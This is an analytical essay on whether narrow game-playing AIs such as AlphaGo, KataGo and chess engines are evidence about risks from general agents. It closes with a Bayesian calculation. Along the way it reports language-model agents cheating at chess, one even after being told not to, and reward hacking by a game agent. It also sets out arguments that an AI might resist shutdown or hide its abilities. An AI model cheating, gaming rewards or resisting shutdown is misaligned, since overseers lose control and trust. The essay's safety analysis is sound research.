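In his December 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that language models give us almost no evidence about the systems that worry him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Those systems would model the world and choose actions for their consequences much as people do, but with inhuman processing power and values. He says the only known systems that think this way are humans and some groups of humans. He compares drawing conclusions about such systems from language models to studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win a philosophical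 debate. Go programs resemble the systems he describes even less than language models do.

One reader agreed that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought well-designed experiments on current AI could still be informative. Ruthenis conceded that his title might overstate his case. Another reader objected to the sharp boundary between AGI and everything else, arguing that AI might have turned out to need goals as strong as a chimpanzee's before it became useful, and that we learned something when it didn't.

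Ruthenis also expected that language models would not produce outstanding scientific discoveries, however large they became. In 2026, OpenAI's general model produced a proof about fluid motion, which makes that view hard to maintain. Current systems may still differ from the ones he fears, but the difference in ability is no longer as clear.

### Does a chess program want to win?

Nate Soares of MIRI gave another reason to expect general agents to be different. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This implies nothing about feelings. In an example he credits to Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled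 itself with apples and plugged itself in.

By this standard, a chess program has a limited kind of want, because being able to win however you move is the same as being able to steer the board toward your checkmate.

Soares's argument concerns tasks that take a long time in a complicated world, such as a large engineering project. Unforeseen obstacles keep coming up in such tasks. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to some target and finding ways around the obstacles. Soares therefore regards being good at long tasks as nearly the same thing as wanting something.

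He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends, and then invented birth control. If an AI pursues such a target persistently enough, a person trying to shut it down is another obstacle to reaching that target.

A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop you if you flip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to carry out its moves. The reader argued that either such a program wants to win, in which case we can't infer anything about real-world behavior from wanting, or it doesn't, in which case long-term planning doesn't require wanting.

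A defender answered that the program's training limits what it can know and learn to value. It receives positions and outputs moves, so no amount of training would teach it about tables and hands. Within those limits, it does steer toward winning. The defender contrasted the program with a system that has learned from all available human data and can output any text. If developers trained this system under extreme pressure never to lose at chess, it might find methods that have nothing to do with the board.

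Another reader doubted that and expected the result to be an ordinary AI assistant that was also very good at chess. Someone else noted that refusing to play is the easiest way to avoid losing.

The defender's answer explains why a chess program does nothing when someone flips the board, but it also accepts much of the objection. If a want extends only as far as a system's inputs and actions, the program's behavior isn't evidence of how a general agent would treat people who got in its way, so we should be neither reassured by its passivity nor alarmed by how persistently it plays to win.

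Christiano raised a more serious problem for Soares. A system might pursue X persistently only because someone asked it to, and pursue Y just as well if asked. People could then control what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test, so he thought much of the essay's force came from switching between two meanings of "want".

A defender quoted an earlier comment by Soares that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A critic replied that you can ask again for the best next action each time something changes.

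The language-model agents that played chess provide mixed evidence on this point. Changing one sentence in the prompt stopped most of the cheating by two of them, which fits Christiano's view. But Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in most games after being explicitly told not to.

Soares called his point vague and almost tautological. When a critic asked for predictions that would distinguish it from rival views, another participant said that nobody yet knew how to measure whether an AI was behaving as a tool or an agent. As long as that is true, game results can do little to support or refute the general theory.

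### How the eight cases differ

"Narrow" can refer to several separate limits, and the cases don't all share them:

| Case | Objective | Possible actions | Model of other players | Learning during use | Margin over humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Exact | Legal moves | Copies of itself | None | Very large for later versions |
| KataGo | Exact | Legal moves | Copies of itself | None, but people retrain it | Large in ordinary play, negative against the cyclic attack |
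| Leela and Stockfish in level games | Exact | Legal moves | Players who find the best replies | None | Very large |
| Leela in odds games | Exact | Legal moves | Imitations of strong human players | None, but people replace its networks | Depends on the handicap |
| Libratus and Pluribus | Exact | Bets, calls and folds | Players who make few mistakes | Overnight additions for Libratus, none for Pluribus | Clear for Libratus, less certain for Pluribus |
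| Cicero | Exact for the score, rough for messages | Orders and free conversation | Predictions for each player | None between games | Not clearly above the best humans |
| MuZero and other video-game agents | An exact score, often a poor guide to the designers' wishes | Game controls | Usually little or none | Usually none | From far above human testers to far below |
| Language-model agents at chess and Go | "Win", with unstated expectations | Moves, files and commands | General knowledge of people and engines | Notes and memory within a task | Well below game engines |

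Writers on superintelligence worry most about a system that can take a wide range of actions, learns during use and far outperforms humans at its task. None of these cases combines all three. Cicero modeled individual players and could write to them, but it was not clearly better than the best human players. KataGo was far stronger than professionals in ordinary play, but it could only place stones or pass.

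Evidence from one of these programs therefore supports a claim about a general agent only to the extent that the two share the features the claim depends on.

### What each claim depends on

An optimizer can find strategies that people don't foresee if it has many options and can search them better than people can. It doesn't need to know about itself or the outside world. AlphaGo and Libratus met both conditions, so their narrowness barely weakens the evidence they give that strong optimizers find unforeseen strategies. A general agent would have more options to search, which should make its strategies harder to foresee.

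Narrowness matters more for the stronger version of the claim, that people won't understand a strategy even after seeing it. Players eventually made sense of move 37, but that is little reassurance about domains such as biology, where people understand the rules less well than they do in Go.

Efficiency is more complicated. Arbital's argument for it was that a superintelligence could use people's own reasoning to correct any bias they predicted in it. KataGo can't do this, because nobody can explain the cyclic attack to it and it can't reflect on a lost game. This difference between KataGo and a general agent bears directly on that argument.

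A commenter on the page tries to turn this reason into a proof. The commenter assumes that an AI won't knowingly be biased, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting the errors in its own predictions. So if people could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

KataGo can't predict its own errors, so its failure doesn't refute the second assumption. But it shows a gap in the proof, which infers that a system better than people at a task is better in every instance. KataGo judges Go positions far better than amateurs do overall, yet it judged rings of stones worse than they did. A general system could likewise be better than people at finding its own mistakes and still miss one that they can see.

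The argument for coherence depends on optimization strong and general enough to remove wasteful behavior. Designers give chess engines a single objective, so these programs should be among the easiest to make coherent. Agents with broader tasks may have several conflicting objectives.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that strong coherence may be unnatural for general intelligence, because humans and other animals don't have it. If so, the mostly consistent evaluations of chess engines are a poor guide to general agents. But a general agent might instead notice and remove its own inconsistencies. Narrowness therefore weakens the evidence from chess engines, but doesn't show whether that evidence overstates or understates how coherent general agents would be.

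A system can exploit a proxy when the proxy differs from what the designers want and the system has some action that takes advantage of the difference. Dharna and colleagues argue that the creativity AlphaGo and Libratus displayed can turn into exploiting the reward when the objective is only a rough proxy. A narrow system has few actions available, so results from games probably understate how many loopholes a general agent could find. But a language model can often work out what people want, and may act on it, whereas the boat that circled a lagoon for points had no way to learn that people wanted it to finish the race. Games are therefore better evidence about the opportunity to exploit a proxy than about whether a general agent will take it.

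Some other claims about superintelligence can't be tested with these programs at all. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that to resist shutdown, an AI must know that it is a computer with an off switch and that switching it off would make its goals less likely to succeed. It must also plan from goals to actions across many domains. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* likewise ties such strategies to an AI's understanding that it runs on a computer, surrounded by programmers, in a world that matters to its goals.

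No Go program meets these conditions, so the narrowness reply is right that a Go program which has never resisted shutdown provides no evidence either way.

### What a counterexample refutes

KataGo is a counterexample to the claim that every superhuman player is efficient at its game. But no Go program can be a counterexample to the claim that every superhuman general agent is efficient, because no Go program is a general agent.

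KataGo still bears on the second, limited claim, because people's reasons for believing that claim may also apply to narrow systems. Suppose someone expects general agents to be efficient because training removes any mistake that seriously hurts performance. That reason applies to KataGo too, yet its blind spot survived. Large rings of stones are rare in ordinary play, so training had little opportunity to remove the mistake, however badly it hurt KataGo's play when it did occur. The same could happen to a general agent in situations that were rare in its training.

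KataGo's failure does not weaken the case of someone who instead expects efficiency because general agents can examine their own reasoning. A defender of the limited claim therefore has to say which reason supports it.

Narrow evidence can be enough by itself to support a claim about what is possible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites superhuman chess, Go and shogi programs to argue that AI can exceed human performance. It then supports the idea of broad superhuman ability with separate evidence, the trend toward more general systems. The argument therefore relies on the games only to show that AI can surpass human skill in several demanding tasks.

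### Failure under favorable conditions

Tseng and colleagues argued that Go programs should be among the easier systems to make robust. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo for a similar reason, expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that if even KataGo had a serious weakness, many other systems probably did too.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is addressed to people who had assumed that greater capability would eliminate such failures. KataGo had a weakness of this kind even though it was already superhuman in ordinary play.

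The reasoning is sound for the features that make Go easy. An exact goal, a short list of legal moves and endless practice games all help a program become robust, so a system without these advantages should be harder to make robust. But Go programs can't learn from a defeat during use, whereas a person can and a general agent might. How much worse a general agent should do depends on how much exact rules and endless practice help compared with the ability to learn from a defeat, which no experiment on KataGo can measure.

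Successes, by contrast, count for less when the system is narrow. Cepheus's almost unexploitable poker is weak evidence that developers can do the same in business or politics, where they would have neither an exact objective nor a problem small enough to solve.

### Citing AlphaGo and dismissing KataGo

Yudkowsky presented AlphaGo in 2016 as an illustration of efficiency and several other ideas about advanced AI. Anyone who accepted AlphaGo as support for those ideas can't dismiss KataGo merely because it is narrow. AlphaGo was equally narrow, and both programs combined a neural network with tree search.

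A person can still treat AlphaGo's surprising moves and KataGo's failure differently by naming a relevant difference between them. AlphaGo illustrated what happens when a system searches more options than people can consider, and it did search that many. KataGo's failure might depend on its inability to learn during use, which is irrelevant to AlphaGo's surprising moves. This defense works for the claim about unforeseen strategies but not for the one about efficiency, because AlphaGo couldn't learn during use either when Yudkowsky used it to illustrate efficiency.

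Yudkowsky drew some distinctions of this kind himself. He compared AlphaGo's deceptively even games to an AI that seems harmless until it wins, but he called the resemblance accidental, since AlphaGo probably wasn't modeling people or hiding its strength. He expected a powerful AI to hide its abilities for a different reason, once it noticed that its goals differed from its programmers'. He therefore did not present AlphaGo as evidence that AI deceives people.

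Skeptics about AI risk have to meet the same standard. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses AlphaZero to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It describes a match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day, and predicts that AlphaZero would still win 100 games before they won one. Skeptics who use a chess program as evidence about the limits of superintelligence can't reject other evidence from chess programs just because chess is narrow.

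Hanson's position is more consistent. He gave AlphaGo Zero little weight in 2017 because it worked in only one domain, and he could give KataGo's failure little weight for the same reason.

### When writers stated the limits

Defenders of a theory can always respond to an awkward result by saying that the theory never applied to such cases. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell when this is legitimate, which was to judge research programs by how they change over time. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) lists one of his requirements, that each new version of a theory predict some novel, unexpected fact. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) explains that a change is ad hoc if it is made only to save the theory and yields no new testable predictions. A program that survives through such changes is degenerating.

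According to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), Lakatos thought that every theory begins in an "ocean of anomalies" and that new programs may need protection. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) adds that he advised scientists not to give up on a program too quickly, because even a very successful one can degenerate for a time. By these standards, KataGo's blind spot doesn't justify abandoning agent foundations, but it is a reason to examine how and when people who accept the field's claims have limited them.

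| Date | Source | Limit or event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Yudkowsky and alexei | The claim may fail for known algorithms that run on a lot of hardware and can't modify themselves |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky on AlphaGo | "Superhuman with bugs" occurs only when AI improves itself little or not at all |
| January 2017 | Yudkowsky on advanced AI | An AI won't resist shutdown until it knows it has an off switch |
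| April 2021 | Carlsmith | The argument concerns systems that plan and understand power |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Announcement of an attack that beats KataGo |
| November 2023 | Soares | Wanting grows with skill at long tasks |
| December 2023 | Ruthenis | Current AI belongs to a different class from the feared systems |

In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) expected any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be strongly optimized, either because developers would need that much optimization to build it or because it would optimize itself. They also stated the exemption that Arbital's page on coherence relies on. It applies only if something stops the AI both from modifying itself and from creating other agents.

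The last edit to Yudkowsky and alexei's page came three months before the match against Lee and almost seven years before the attack on KataGo, so nobody can fairly call the exemption an excuse for KataGo. But the exemption seems to cover any frozen network that developers trained with a known method and that can't alter itself or create other agents, so the theory has little bearing on many systems in use. Language-model agents that can write programs and start copies of themselves may fall outside the exemption, so the theory should apply better to them.

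Arbital also warns that a safe development method shouldn't depend on advanced agents being coherent. KataGo's failure is a practical reason not to depend on them being efficient either.

Yudkowsky made his remark about bugs after AlphaGo lost game 4, so it was an after-the-fact explanation of that game. But it fit the limit from 2015, and it also implied that other superhuman programs without self-improvement might have serious flaws. The attack on KataGo confirmed this long afterward.

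But in the same essay, Yudkowsky applied the efficiency argument to chess programs "without amendment". He also anticipated superhuman Go programs without bugs, which would show why AlphaGo's games had seemed even. He was therefore treating narrow programs as relevant evidence before the results were known, so a defender can't now say that he always meant efficiency to apply only to general agents.

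The statements about shutdown and power also came before the KataGo result. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, limited the worry about off switches to AIs that know they have one and understand how its use would affect their goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a similar restriction. As quoted in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, he considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans using models of the world, and represent fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Because these limits were set early, people who worry about power-seeking don't have to explain why chess engines never sought power.

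Soares and Ruthenis wrote about a year after the attack on KataGo, and both were responding to language models. Using their arguments to dismiss the KataGo result would mean limiting the efficiency claim after seeing that result. The limit could still be right, since people sometimes learn from a failure what their theory should have said. But to avoid being ad hoc, it should also lead to new predictions.

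One such prediction is that a general agent that learns during use would lose to a trick like the cyclic attack once or twice, then stop losing to it and to close variants. Another is that general systems would have fewer predictable flaws than narrow programs that exceed humans by a similar margin. Researchers can begin to test this second prediction, because general models are now superhuman in parts of mathematics. If lasting, predictable flaws turned up in these models' mathematical work, people could no longer defend the claim by limiting it to general agents.

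### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much narrowness should reduce the weight of a result. The numbers here are illustrative. Take the claim that superhuman systems have no flaws that people can learn to exploit. Suppose a serious search of a particular program finds such a flaw with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and applies to narrow systems, and with probability 0.7 if the claim is false or true only of general systems.

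Let r be the relevance of narrow systems, meaning the probability that the claim applies to them if it is true. The probability of finding a flaw if the claim is true is then

0.1r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.6r.

If the search finds a flaw, the odds on the claim fall by a factor of 0.7/(0.7 − 0.6r). If it finds none, they rise by a factor of (0.3 + 0.6r)/0.3. For someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim, the results are:

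| Relevance of narrow systems | Factor against the claim if a flaw is found | New confidence | Factor for the claim if none is found | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 12.5% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 19% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 36% | 2 | 67% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

At 50% relevance, a flaw still counts against the claim, but far less than at full relevance. Even a 10% chance that the claim doesn't apply to narrow systems reduces the factor from 7 to 4.4. Relevance can differ between claims, but for any one claim, the same figure must apply to favorable and unfavorable results. Someone who sets it at zero for KataGo must also set it at zero for a Go program that survives every attack.

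The calculation also shows what it costs to limit a claim after a bad result. Take someone who begins at 50% relevance and then learns of a flaw. Their confidence in the claim falls to 36%. If the claim is nevertheless true, it is now much less likely to apply to narrow systems. That probability falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.1)/0.4 = 0.125.

A person who learns of the flaw can therefore reasonably conclude that the claim probably concerns only general agents, as long as they also become less confident in the claim itself. Later favorable results from narrow systems should then raise their confidence less. If a search of a similar program found no flaw, the odds on the claim would rise by a factor of only 1.25, whereas they would have doubled before the first flaw was found.
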